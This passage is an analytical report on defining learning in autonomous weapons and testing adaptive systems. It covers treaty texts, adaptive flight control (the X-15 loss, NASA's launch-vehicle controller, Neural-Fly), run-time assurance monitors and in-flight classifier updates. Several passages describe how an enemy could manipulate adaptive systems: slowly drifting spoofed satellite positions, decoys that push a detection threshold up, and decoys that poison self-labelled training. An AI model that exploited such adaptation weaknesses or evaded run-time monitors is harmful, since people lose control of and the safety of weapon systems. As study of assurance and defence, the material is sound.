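In a 2018 working paper, China listed "evolution" among five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, and it returned to the idea in 2022. An evolving weapon learns autonomously by interacting with its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations". The other four characteristics are lethality, a complete absence of human control, the impossibility of stopping the weapon, and indiscriminate effects.

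A weapon would have to meet all five of China's criteria, so one that learned freely but had a working off switch would not fit the description. The evolution criterion is demanding even on its own, because the weapon would have to acquire an ability that nobody intended it to have. A classifier that adjusts its weights and becomes better at recognising tanks has learned, but it would not meet this criterion because its designers expected the improvement.

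The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets a lower threshold for what counts as learning in use. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, raises the concern that machine learning can change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, and that the weapon may then apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. By that definition, a munition that circles for six hours and updates its weights in the fifth changes during an attack, while a classifier that engineers retrain in the hangar changes before the next attack starts.

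The ICRC also holds that a state must repeat its legal review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. This test depends on which function is affected, so even a very small change can require a new review. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 changes no weights, but a weapon that attacks without waiting for an operator will then strike objects it would previously have ignored. Raising the roll gain would usually not affect how a weapon selects or engages targets, but it might in a munition that dives onto its target, because steering affects what the munition hits.

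The ICRC, however, recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether or not the weapons learn. A weapon that retuned one number within well-tested limits could therefore pass this test, while a frozen model could fail it by being opaque. The paper doesn't cover decision-support software or weapons whose only autonomy is in functions such as navigation, so it doesn't address the planning agent.

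The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a working draft from the UN expert group, would require states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The preceding clause concerns limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. If those are the mission parameters, a weapon could keep learning as long as it stayed within them.

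Learning can change a limit in practice without changing the setting that defines it. Suppose the permitted target type is "tank", and an online weight update makes the classifier label some tractors as tanks. The mission file still lists "tank", but the weapon now attacks those tractors too. A lawyer who compared only the mission files would find no modification, even though an examination of what the weapon would strike would reveal a serious one. The word "significantly" also leaves open how large a change must be, since it sets no numerical threshold.

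The December clause was a draft, so it is better evidence of how negotiators tried to deal with learning than of what states have accepted. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version dated 5 June 2026, and the group's chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Six months earlier, the Congressional Research Service had noted that international forums had no agreed definition.

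Observers disagreed about the report's value. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that it did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Løvold called it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control". On that view, "human intervention" might mean approving limits before launch, with nobody watching afterwards.

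The treaty's review conference in November 2026 left these questions open. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an international instrument and postponed deciding whether that instrument would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

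Løvold describes how the mandate was narrowed during the final night. The proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but the decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Because consensus is required, any one state can block a clause on learning, and a binding international definition is unlikely before the end of 2028.

### The definitions applied to the four kinds of change

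The answers below are interpretations, because very few of these texts mention all four kinds of change. The answers in the Chinese, ICRC and UN entries apply to a version of the drone that attacks without waiting for its operator. The planning agent still only drafts plans.

| Definition or rule | Online weight update | On-board parameter adaptation | In-context adaptation and memory | Retraining between missions |
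| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell | Learning if results improve | Learning if results improve | Learning if results improve | Learning if results improve |
| Farrell and Baker | Learning if the system can recall it later | Adaptation, unless it stores settings for reuse | Learning only if notes persist | Learning, with people doing the work |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Continuous learning | Gain: no. Threshold: arguable | No | Has its own term |
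| OECD | Adaptiveness | Probably adaptiveness | Probably adaptiveness | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Adaptiveness | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Aviation regulators | Still learning | Not addressed | Already learned, if only the weights matter | Already learned, in a new version |
| U.S. Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | A change that needs testing | Depends how engineers list operating states | Planner outside the directive | A change that needs testing |
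| Political Declaration | Self-learning | Arguable | Probably continuous updating | Possibly continuous updating |
| UK reliability principle | Learning | Arguable | Probably learning or evolving | Probably evolving |
| China | Only if abilities grow beyond expectations | No | Planner is not a weapon | No |
| ICRC | A concern if it makes effects unpredictable | Threshold: may need a new review. Gain: usually not | Outside the paper | New review if targeting changes |
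| CCW GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | Restricted if it alters mission parameters | Restricted if it alters mission parameters | Planner is not a weapon | Not restricted, because people intervene |

The texts differ least on online weight updates, which nearly all of them cover in some form, although China and the UN draft attach conditions. The entries for retraining differ mainly because some definitions cover only changes that a system makes by itself. Retraining may change a classifier's behavior more than a few small updates in flight would, so who or what made a change does not reliably indicate its size.

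The definitions disagree most about memory. A planning agent that saves notes is clearly learning under Farrell and Baker's criterion, because it recalls what it found earlier when a similar order arrives, but it isn't learning under the ISO definition. The weapons texts mostly don't cover it because it isn't a weapon. A defence ministry could therefore truthfully report that it fields no continuously learning systems while its staff rely on an agent with six months of unchecked notes.

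The dispute over small parameter changes is about which parameters matter. A control engineer would see the gain and the threshold as similar, since both follow current conditions, but a lawyer using the ICRC test would see them as very different, because the threshold helps determine what the weapon attacks.

### Changed weights or changed behaviour

One way to resolve the confusion is to define learning by mechanism, as any change to the system's weights. Engineers can check for this easily by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the weight file, before and after a mission. If even one weight differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ too. Nobody has to judge whether the change was large or harmful, and a manufacturer cannot dispute the result. Such a rule is also easy to write into a contract.

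The main objection is that the field-adaptive design described earlier, which stores new skills in a separate memory, would pass every fingerprint check while acquiring abilities nobody had tested, and so would the planning agent. The check also gives false alarms. If engineers compress the weight file to fit a smaller chip, nearly every number in it may change slightly while the classifier's answers stay almost the same.

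If the fingerprint also included gains, thresholds and notes, it would catch the changes it now misses, but it would also change whenever the system adjusted to a gust of wind. A programme could exclude quantities that move only within tested limits. To set those limits, testers would have to know how the quantities affect the system's behaviour, so they could not decide what to exclude from the mechanism alone.

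The alternative is to define learning by effect. A system has learned if its behaviour has changed and the change outlasts the conditions that caused it. This definition covers a lasting shift in the threshold and a saved note that alters later plans. It excludes the compressed file if the answers stay the same, and the gain that returns to 2.0 when the ice melts. Unlike Mitchell's definition, it includes changes for the worse, and it is closer to what a commander needs to know.

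The weakness of defining learning as a change in behaviour is that somebody has to find the change. Suppose an update makes a classifier mislabel ambulances seen from one side, which affects one frame in 2,000. If engineers compared the old and new versions on 1,000 randomly chosen frames, they would have about a 61% chance of seeing no difference and concluding that the classifier had not learned.

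The planning agent can be harder to test. A note about the northern valley may have no effect until an order concerns that valley, so a month of comparisons using other orders could miss it. Officials would also have to decide how large a difference counts and how long it must last, and a programme under pressure to deliver could choose lenient thresholds for both.

Engineers can use the two definitions together by comparing the system's behaviour whenever its fingerprint changes, to see whether the change mattered. This suits the classifier, whose weights should rarely change without a reason. It works less well for the planning agent, whose stored notes change every working day. Engineers would have to run the comparison every working day, and it would often miss the effect of a single note on a single kind of order.

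## On-board parameter adaptation

Aircraft were adjusting their own controls in flight decades before they carried neural networks. Air pushes much harder on an aileron at high speed near the ground than in the thin air at high altitude, so a gain that suits one condition may be far too strong or too weak in the other. Engineers can handle this with gain scheduling, in which they calculate a table of gains in advance and the controller looks up the right one for the current speed and altitude. But the table covers only conditions its designers foresaw, which won't include a torn aileron. An adaptive controller calculates the gain during the flight from how the aircraft responds.

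### The update rule

Take the hypothetical drone whose aileron is damaged. Its controller contains a reference model, a few equations that describe how the drone ought to respond to a command. Many times a second, the controller goes through four steps:

1. It calculates the desired roll rate from the reference model and reads the actual rate from the gyroscopes.
2. It subtracts the actual rate from the desired one to get the error.
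3. It changes the roll gain in proportion to the error.
4. If the new gain is outside the permitted range, it uses the nearest limit instead. This is called clipping.

In one line:

new gain = clip(old gain + γ × e × φ)

Here e is the error and γ (gamma) is the adaptation rate, a small number that the designers choose. φ (phi) gives the direction the gain must move to reduce the error. For the drone, it is +1 in a roll to the right and −1 in a roll to the left. Without φ, a sluggish drone would raise its gain in right rolls and lower it in left rolls.

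Suppose the damage has removed 23% of the aileron's effect. In a right turn the drone should roll at 20 degrees per second but rolls at only 15.4, so the error is 4.6. If γ is 0.01, the gain rises from 2.000 to 2.046. The next error is slightly smaller, and so is the next change. If the turn continues and the drone responds promptly, the gain reaches about 2.55 after 30 updates and levels off near 2.6, where the damaged drone rolls at 20 degrees per second again.

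Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace this approach to the "MIT rule" of 1958, which adjusts a control parameter in the direction that reduces the error. This is gradient descent, the basic method used to train image classifiers. Engineers were using similar rules for pattern recognition in the same years.

### Why testing 125 settings is not enough

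Suppose the drone adapts three gains, for roll, pitch and yaw, and clips each to between 1.0 and 3.0. Testers can try each gain at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, which gives 125 combinations. At ten minutes of simulated flight each, the sweep takes about 21 hours. Engineers can usually estimate how the drone will behave between the tested values, as they do between tested airspeeds for an aircraft.

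Nobody could test every combination of weight values for even a small neural network. Five values for each of a million weights would give 5 to the power of one million combinations, a number with almost 700,000 digits. Testers would also have no obvious range of values to try for each weight.

The sweep of the gains has a serious gap, however, because it holds the gains constant in all 125 runs. If a programmer had set γ to 0.3 instead of 0.01 on the damaged drone, the first update would take the gain from 2.0 to 3.38, and the controller would clip it to 3.0. The drone would then roll too fast, at 23.1 degrees per second, and the next update would cut the gain to 2.07. That is too low, so the gain would return to 3.0 and keep jumping between the two values until the turn ended. The drone might fly perfectly well with either gain held constant, because the fault is in the adjustment, which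 the sweep did not test.

Testers can also simulate the adjustment, but they must then choose sequences of events rather than settings, and no set like the 125 combinations covers them all. The result may depend on when the damage occurs, what the drone is doing at the time and which gusts follow.

Control theorists ran into this problem early. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the MIT rule can become unstable if there is enough delay between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Researchers turned to a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in which they find a quantity, somewhat like energy, and prove that the aircraft and its update rule together can only reduce it. By the early 1980s it was clear that an outside disturbance, or some motion missing from the designers' equations, could still destabilize a rule that had been proved stable. Later designs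 changed the rule to tolerate both.

Physical limits cause similar trouble. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) describes a simulated aircraft whose control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. An adaptive controller became unstable when its update rule didn't account for these limits. A surface already at its limit can't correct the error any further, but the rule keeps changing the gain in response to the remaining error.

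An aircraft can be in danger while its control system is still adapting, even if the adaptation succeeds. In one flight test in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021), researchers deliberately made a remotely piloted aircraft less stable in roll. The aircraft at first strayed far from its commanded motion. The system then updated its control laws, and the oscillations died down for a while. A tester who scored only this later period would have missed the most dangerous part of the flight.

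### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which raised each gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the tremble below a preset size. This was meant to give the pilot the highest usable gain at any altitude without measuring air density.

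According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system flew 65 times and steadied the aircraft early in its return to the atmosphere, when conditions changed fastest. On a simulator, it gave acceptable handling to versions of the aircraft that a pilot could not have flown unaided. The system and its backup circuits compensated so well that pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed. This is convenient in flight, but adaptation can also hide a fault from the person who needs to know about it.

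Its weakness was its reliance on the tremble, which other signals could imitate or mask. Electrical noise and vigorous use of the stick could lower the gain just when the pilot needed it. Large commands could drive the electronics to their limits and mask the tremble, so the system raised the gain past the point of stability. The surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as they could move. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, trouble in one could remove control of the other, and on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

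Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin about half a minute later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began the self-sustaining oscillation, with the control surfaces moving at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

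The motor, not the adaptive system, started the emergency, and it was on board because managers had not required anyone to test experimental equipment under the conditions of a high-altitude flight. The adaptive system also had nothing to do with the ground controllers' decision to continue after Adams reported malfunction lights, or with the attitude display, which had two modes and, as NASA (2015) notes, did not indicate which was in use. But the adaptive system's design did allow a fault in the controller to interfere with the pilot's control, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from the system's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the system off when he changed to manual control, as he was supposed to. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted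 it in time.

Investigators have disagreed about the pilot. According to a NASA history, the accident board believed that Adams was distracted, misread an instrument and may have had vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. The breakup itself is less disputed. A caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, drawing on a NASA report, attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". That explanation is reasonable for the last 17 seconds but leaves out the preceding three and a half minutes.

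A sweep of fixed gains would have shown only that the maximum gain was unsafe in dense air, which the designers already knew. They were relying on the system to lower the gain as the aircraft descended, and a fixed-gain test can't show whether it will do that after a spin. The 64 earlier flights without a loss were not much reassurance either. Even if we treat them as independent trials of an unchanged aircraft, they only put a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the chance of losing the aircraft on the next flight.

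*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) described the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That record is encouraging, though few crewed vehicles have had such a system.

### How NASA tested an adaptive rocket

NASA later put an adaptive controller on its Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions. It adjusts k, a number that multiplies the commands from an ordinary gain-scheduled controller. When k is 1, the adaptive part has no effect. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give a simplified version of the rule:

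(1/c) × rate of change of k = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

The signal yₑ grows when the rocket departs from its reference model, and yₛ grows when the engine-steering commands oscillate rapidly. The constants Kₑ and Kₛ set how strongly each signal affects k, and c sets how quickly k responds. The last term pulls k back towards 1. For example, if Kₑyₑ stays at 0.3 and Kₛyₛ at 0.1, k settles at 1.2. It returns to 1 once both signals disappear, so the controller keeps no memory of what happened. It also does not keep raising the gain until the vehicle is on the edge of instability, as the X-15's system did.

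The designers limited k to between 0.5 and 2.0. This was a natural choice because engineers already required the ordinary controller to remain stable if its gain was wrong by a factor of two in either direction. That requirement covers a constant error, but VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017) point out in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* that it does not account for a gain that varies during flight.

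The usual simulations had a different problem. They varied about 450 quantities, including wind, thrust and the sloshing of fuel, but the ordinary controller coped with all of them and left the adaptive part with little to do. The rocket passed, and the engineers learned very little about the adaptation. They brought in several other methods, each with its own blind spot:

| Method | What it examined | What it left out |
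| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-gain analysis | The rocket with k held constant at values from 0.5 to 2.0 | Changes in k during flight |
| Circle criterion, a conservative stability test | How far k could vary over time without causing instability | The rule that actually moves k |
| Lyapunov proof | The terms that raise k and return it to 1, after changes to the design | The term that lowers k during vibration |
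| Simulations with wider variation | Most quantities varied by twice the usual amount | Wider variation in structural flexing and the steering actuators |
| Stressing cases | 48 scenarios built to make the adaptive part work hard | Failures that nobody thought of |

In detailed simulations, the adaptive part let the rocket tolerate a gain error about 1.8 times as large, on average, as it could without it, but slightly less delay. The engineers also loaded the software onto an F/A-18 fighter and flew about a hundred rocket-like trajectories. They used describing functions, an old technique for predicting when a control system will oscillate, to examine the term that the Lyapunov proof could not cover. In NASA's account, Jeb Orr, who helped analyse the X-15 accident, says that designers who relied on simulation alone might not have found that aircraft's oscillation.

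The first launch, in November 2022, went as planned. VanZwieten and colleagues report that k stayed within 10% of 1 except in yaw, when the two boosters burned out slightly differently. Roll activity was higher than the simulations had predicted, apparently because of friction in the engine bearings. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part makes little adjustment when a flight goes normally, but the evidence that it could save a failing rocket still comes from the simulations and the fighter tests.

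This work took well over a decade from the first concept, although the algorithm adjusts only one number per axis. NASA had reason to be careful because the rocket was meant to carry people, and it did so in April 2026, according to Space Foundation's *How the Artemis II Mission Lifted 6 Million Pounds Into Space* (2026). NASA had examined the update rule and its limits as well as the gains, so when k moves from 1.0 to 1.2 during an ascent, the rocket is still the system that the engineers tested. It would become a different system if somebody raised Kₑ or widened the limits. NASA kept the stressing cases so that engineers could rerun them after a change to the algorithm or the vehicle.

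NASA was approving its own rocket, however, whereas a civil manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a study for NASA, Siddhartha Bhattacharyya and colleagues explained that civil certification requires a system's correct behaviour to be completely specified and verified before it operates. An adaptive controller can come close to meeting that standard if the specification covers the rule for adjusting the gains and the rule's limits, but not if it only lists approved gains.

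### Position filters and detection thresholds

Much military equipment adapts without anyone calling it learning. A drone's navigation filter, for instance, combines a predicted position with a satellite reading. Suppose the predicted position is 1,000 metres along the route and the satellite reading is 1,010 metres. If the filter gives the reading a weight of 0.3, it estimates 1,003 metres. If recent readings have been erratic, an adaptive filter might lower the weight to 0.1 and estimate 1,001 metres.

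Like the flight controller, the filter measures an error and adjusts a number in response. People probably don't call this learning because the drone acquires no new skill. But an enemy can still exploit it by transmitting a false satellite position that shifts very gradually. The readings will be steady and plausible, so the filter may keep relying on them while the drone wanders off course.

Detection thresholds have a similar weakness. Suppose the drone's software adjusts the classifier's threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 so that the operator sees about ten proposed targets an hour. The enemy sets out many cheap decoys that each score 0.90. The software raises the threshold to 0.80 to hold the number down, and a real truck that scores 0.75 disappears from the operator's screen. Testers who had tried thresholds across the whole range would know how many vehicles the drone misses at 0.80,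 but they might not have considered that the enemy could push the threshold there. Adaptive radar and electronic-warfare receivers, which adjust to background signals, can be manipulated in a similar way.

Clipping helps in these cases because it limits how far the enemy can push the number. The permitted range therefore deserves as much attention as the starting value, since a range wide enough to cope with any haze may also let an opponent blind the drone.

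### Neural-Fly

The arguments so far depend on the adapted quantities being few and meaningful. Neural-Fly, which Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology published in 2022, is harder to classify because it combines a neural network with an adaptive controller. It estimates the force of the wind on a small drone as a weighted sum:

wind force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

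In the earlier update rule, φ was +1 or −1. Here a neural network calculates a set of φ values, called features, from the drone's speed, attitude and motor commands. The researchers trained the network in advance on 12 minutes of flight data and then froze it. In flight, the drone adjusts only the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on, using its errors in following the path and predicting the force.

The researchers flew the drone in figures of eight in front of a wall of fans. In still air, it strayed from its intended path by about 3 centimetres on average. In a wind of 12.1 metres per second, twice the strongest wind in the training data, it strayed by about 9 centimetres, compared with about 22 for a conventional nonlinear controller. One rival method without a neural network kept the error to about 10 centimetres in the same wind, so the network accounts for only part of the improvement. The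 experiment shows that the frozen features remained useful in stronger wind of the same general kind, but it is much weaker evidence that they would help with ice or a broken propeller.

In 2024 Elena-Sorina Lupu and colleagues extended the idea by adding features from camera images so that ground vehicles could adapt to the terrain. In 2025 Sunbochen Tang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used training to choose the form of the update rule as well as the features. That may improve performance, but it makes the adjustment process, the part NASA's engineers worked hardest to keep simple, a product of training.

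Whether Neural-Fly counts as a frozen model depends, as with the detection threshold, on where engineers draw the boundary of the model. Its network doesn't change in flight, but its coefficients change many times a second, and one could equally regard them as the network's last layer of weights.

Neural-Fly lacks some of the simple controller's advantages for testing. Testing every combination of five values for each of its 12 coefficients would take about 244 million runs. The coefficients also have no individual physical meaning, so it's harder to choose sensible limits for them. The researchers could still prove that the tracking error shrinks to within a certain bound, because the features are fixed and the coefficients only scale them. The bound depends on how well the features represent the real forces, which nobody knows in advance for conditions unlike the training flights.

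### Run-time assurance

If engineers can't fully test the adaptive part, they can limit the damage it does by using run-time assurance, which the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends. In a flight controller, a monitor switches to a simple, well-tested controller when the adaptive one approaches a safety limit. The F-16 fighter already uses a related system, in which software takes over from the pilot and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

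The monitor has to act before the drone reaches its limit, because recovery takes time. Suppose the drone must not go below 50 metres and is descending at 10 metres per second. Detecting the problem and switching to the backup controller takes half a second, during which the drone falls 5 metres. The backup controller can then slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second, so the drone falls another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres before it stops descending. Detection and switching must therefore begin at 65 metres or higher.

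If those figures are right, the drone stays above 50 metres whatever the adaptive controller does, even if the controller has a bad gain, a faulty update rule or a million untested weights. This is a much stronger result than any number of successful flights could give, because it doesn't depend on the adaptive controller.

But the figures have to be right. Suppose ice has halved the backup controller's ability to slow the descent, so that it needs 20 metres instead of 10 and the drone drops to 40 metres before levelling off. This is a problem because ice and damage are the reasons for having an adaptive controller. The backup may have passed its tests on an intact drone and then have to fly a damaged one, which the adaptive controller was handling better. Engineers can allow for some damage by switching to the backup earlier, but if they allow for too much, the backup will keep taking over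 when nothing is wrong and the drone will lose most of the benefit of adapting.

The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the altimeter reads 30 metres too high, the drone will be at 35 metres when the monitor switches. The X-15 had a crude version of run-time assurance because the pilot could turn off the adaptive system, but Adams needed to do this while his instruments were failing and his workload was very high. An automatic switch would not have depended on him remembering to act, although the same electrical fault might have affected it.

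The method works best for limits that a sensor can measure, such as height, speed or distance from a boundary. It is much less useful for the drone's classifier. A monitor can check that the threshold is between 0.60 and 0.80, but to check whether a proposed target is a tank, it would need a more reliable way of recognising tanks than the classifier.

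## Online weight updates

A flight controller that adapts its roll gain can calculate its errors because gyroscopes measure how fast the drone actually rolled. But when an image classifier gives an object a score of 0.62, nothing on board can confirm whether the object was really a vehicle. A drone that updates its classifier's weights in flight therefore needs a substitute for that information, and many of the risks come from the substitute used.

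### One step on one weight

The drone would use gradient descent, as the engineers did in training. Take a classifier with a single weight, w. It receives one number, x, which describes an object (how sharply its outline stands out from the ground, for example), and calculates a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1 and an input of 0.5, the score is 0.62.

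To learn from the object, the software needs a label, y, which is 1 for a vehicle and 0 for anything else. It uses the label to calculate the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the label. For the loss that engineers normally use with this kind of classifier, the slope is (p − y) × x, so the update is

new w = w − learning rate × (p − y) × x

The learning rate is the step size. Suppose it is 1 and the label is "vehicle". Then p − y is −0.38, the slope is −0.19, and the weight rises to 1.19. The same object now scores 0.64. If the label had been "not a vehicle", the weight would have fallen to 0.69 and the score to 0.59.

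The new weight also applies to every other object. An object with an input of 1 used to score 0.73 and now scores 0.77, although the software has received no information about it. This is how a classifier generalises from its examples, but it also means one bad example can affect unrelated objects.

A real classifier has millions of weights, and one step moves nearly all of them slightly. The software finds the slopes by working backwards through the network from the loss, using intermediate results that it had to store on the way forwards. Training therefore needs much more memory and computation than inference. Ultralytics (2026), a company that makes object-detection models, reports that small computers like those on drones can run a finished model, but retraining one takes far more computing power.

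### Training on its own guesses

Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019), in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems*, pointed out that data collected in deployment usually has no labels, so engineers can't use it directly for retraining. The drone's operator already approves or rejects proposed targets, so the software could treat each decision as a label. But the operator sees only what the classifier proposes, so if it misses a truck under a net, nobody corrects the mistake. Training only on rejections would be worse, because every new example would be labeled "not a vehicle" and every update would tend to lower the classifier's scores.

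The other obvious remedy is self-labelling, in which the software treats the classifier's own guess as the right answer. In the one-weight example, it rounds 0.62 up to 1 and trains on the label "vehicle". The score rises to 0.64 whether or not the guess was right. The next video frame is almost identical, so the software repeats the step. After five updates, which take a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second, the score is 0.72, even though the software has gained no new information about the object. That score exceeds the drone's detection threshold of 0.70, so the operator sees a proposed target.

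Designers can reduce the problem by training only on confident guesses, for example those scored above 0.95 or below 0.05. Suppose 1,000 guesses pass this filter and 20 of them are wrong. If the 20 errors are scattered over many kinds of object, the 980 correct labels will probably outweigh them. If all 20 involve the same kind of decoy, training reinforces the same mistake 20 times. An enemy who knew how the drone learned could supply those decoys on purpose.

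Work on language models shows that self-labelling can succeed when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each mathematics problem many times, treated the most common answer as correct, and trained the model to agree with it. On a set of competition problems, the score of one seven-billion-weight model rose from about 13% to about 40% without anyone supplying an answer. If a model gets a problem right in four attempts out of ten and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other six, the right answer is still the most common. A drone choosing between "vehicle" and "not a vehicle" lacks this advantage, because its six wrong answers would all be the same and would outnumber the four right ones.

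There is also some doubt about what the mathematics result measures, because part of the improvement may have come from skills that the model already had and that almost any further training would have brought out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model from the same family improved greatly at mathematics even when they rewarded its answers at random.

A system can sometimes get a reliable label by other means. A drone that scores an object from 3 kilometres away and then flies closer can use the later, clearer view to label the earlier frames, though only for objects that it approaches. In 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues used another method, which they called test-time training. Their software rotated each new image by a known angle and trained the network to predict that angle, so the label was always correct. Learning to predict the angle helps the network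 recognise vehicles only if both tasks depend on the same features of the image.

Electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radars and radios, provides more direct feedback. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) describes systems that compare an action's expected effect with its observed effect. If the drone's jammer transmits and the enemy radar loses track of the drone, that is some evidence that the jamming technique worked. The evidence is imperfect because the radar's crew might have turned to another target for an unrelated reason.

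### Catastrophic forgetting

Updates can do harm even if every label is correct. Suppose the input to the one-weight classifier is now the darkness of a patch of ground. In summer, dark patches are mostly vehicles, and with a weight of 1, a patch with a darkness of 1 scores 0.73. The drone then moves to a snowfield, where dark patches are mostly rocks. An operator correctly labels two rocks with a darkness of 1 as "not a vehicle". At a learning rate of 1, the two updates lower the weight to 0.27 and then to −0.30. The score for these rocks improves to 0.43, but a summer vehicle of the same darkness now gets that score too, so the classifier will miss it when the drone returns to the valley.

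Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a learning system to lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new. A large network has enough weights to treat rocks in snow and vehicles in grass differently. But gradient descent may not find weights that do this, because it reduces the loss only on the examples it receives, and the drone over the snowfield collects no summer examples.

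Recent language models have the same weakness. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write study notes about a passage and then update its weights on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without access to the text, rose from 33% to 47%. As they repeated the process with new passages, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined.

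The usual defence against forgetting is rehearsal, in which the software mixes stored examples of the old conditions into each new batch. A drone would need to carry those images, and an enemy could recover them from a wreck. Designers can also penalise updates that move the model too far from its starting point, which limits forgetting but also limits learning. They can also keep a labelled set of old images on board and test the model on it after every update. This would detect the damage in the snowfield example only if the set included dark summer vehicles.

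### Changing only a few layers

Since full retraining is slow and risky, many designs leave most of the network unchanged. A deep network processes an image in layers. The early layers turn pixels into features, such as edges and shapes, and the last layer combines the features into a score for each class. Haigh recommends training the whole network before the mission, freezing it, and then retraining only the last layer or a small separate classifier in flight. The reason is that deep networks can't learn from a single example online, and in electronic warfare there may be only one. If a missile radar switches to an unrecorded mode, the aircraft could be shot down before it observes that mode again.

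Updating only the last layer greatly reduces the number of values that change. If the frozen layers produce 200 features and there are five classes, the last layer has 1,000 weights and five constants, one for each class. But changing only a few values can still change the network's behaviour a lot. Suppose an object gets a total of 2 for "tractor" and 1 for "truck", which the network converts into a 73% score for "tractor" if those are the only plausible classes. If an update raises the constant for "truck" by 2, the network labels the object a truck with a score of 73%, and does the same to every other object with similar totals. The frozen layers also limit what the network can learn. If they respond in the same way to a bush and a new kind of camouflage net, no change to the last layer can separate the two.

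Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who produced record-breaking graphics code with a language model that trained during use, also trained far fewer numbers than the model contains. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a compact correction to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA correction of the size they used has about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Each run cost around $500.

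The method also worked outside graphics code. It improved the best known bound on a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. On a biology task, removing noise from single-cell measurements, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best human entry. This is strong evidence that changing a model's weights during use can give it something it didn't have before.

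It is weaker evidence for a drone. A computer can score each attempt at these problems exactly, by timing the code or checking the bound, so the training didn't have to rely on the model's own guesses. The training also favoured the single best attempt over the average because, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain, a model can do badly on average and still succeed if it sets a new record once. A commander, by contrast, needs a classifier to be right about almost every object.

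### The Navy's deck-tracking study

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) describes an attempt by engineers at the Naval Air Warfare Center in Lakehurst, New Jersey, to build safeguards around a classifier that keeps learning in use. The engineers were working towards software for automatic deck tracking on aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. Their tests used small grey images of digits, rotated by different angles to imitate a changing environment, rather than a ship or pictures of one.

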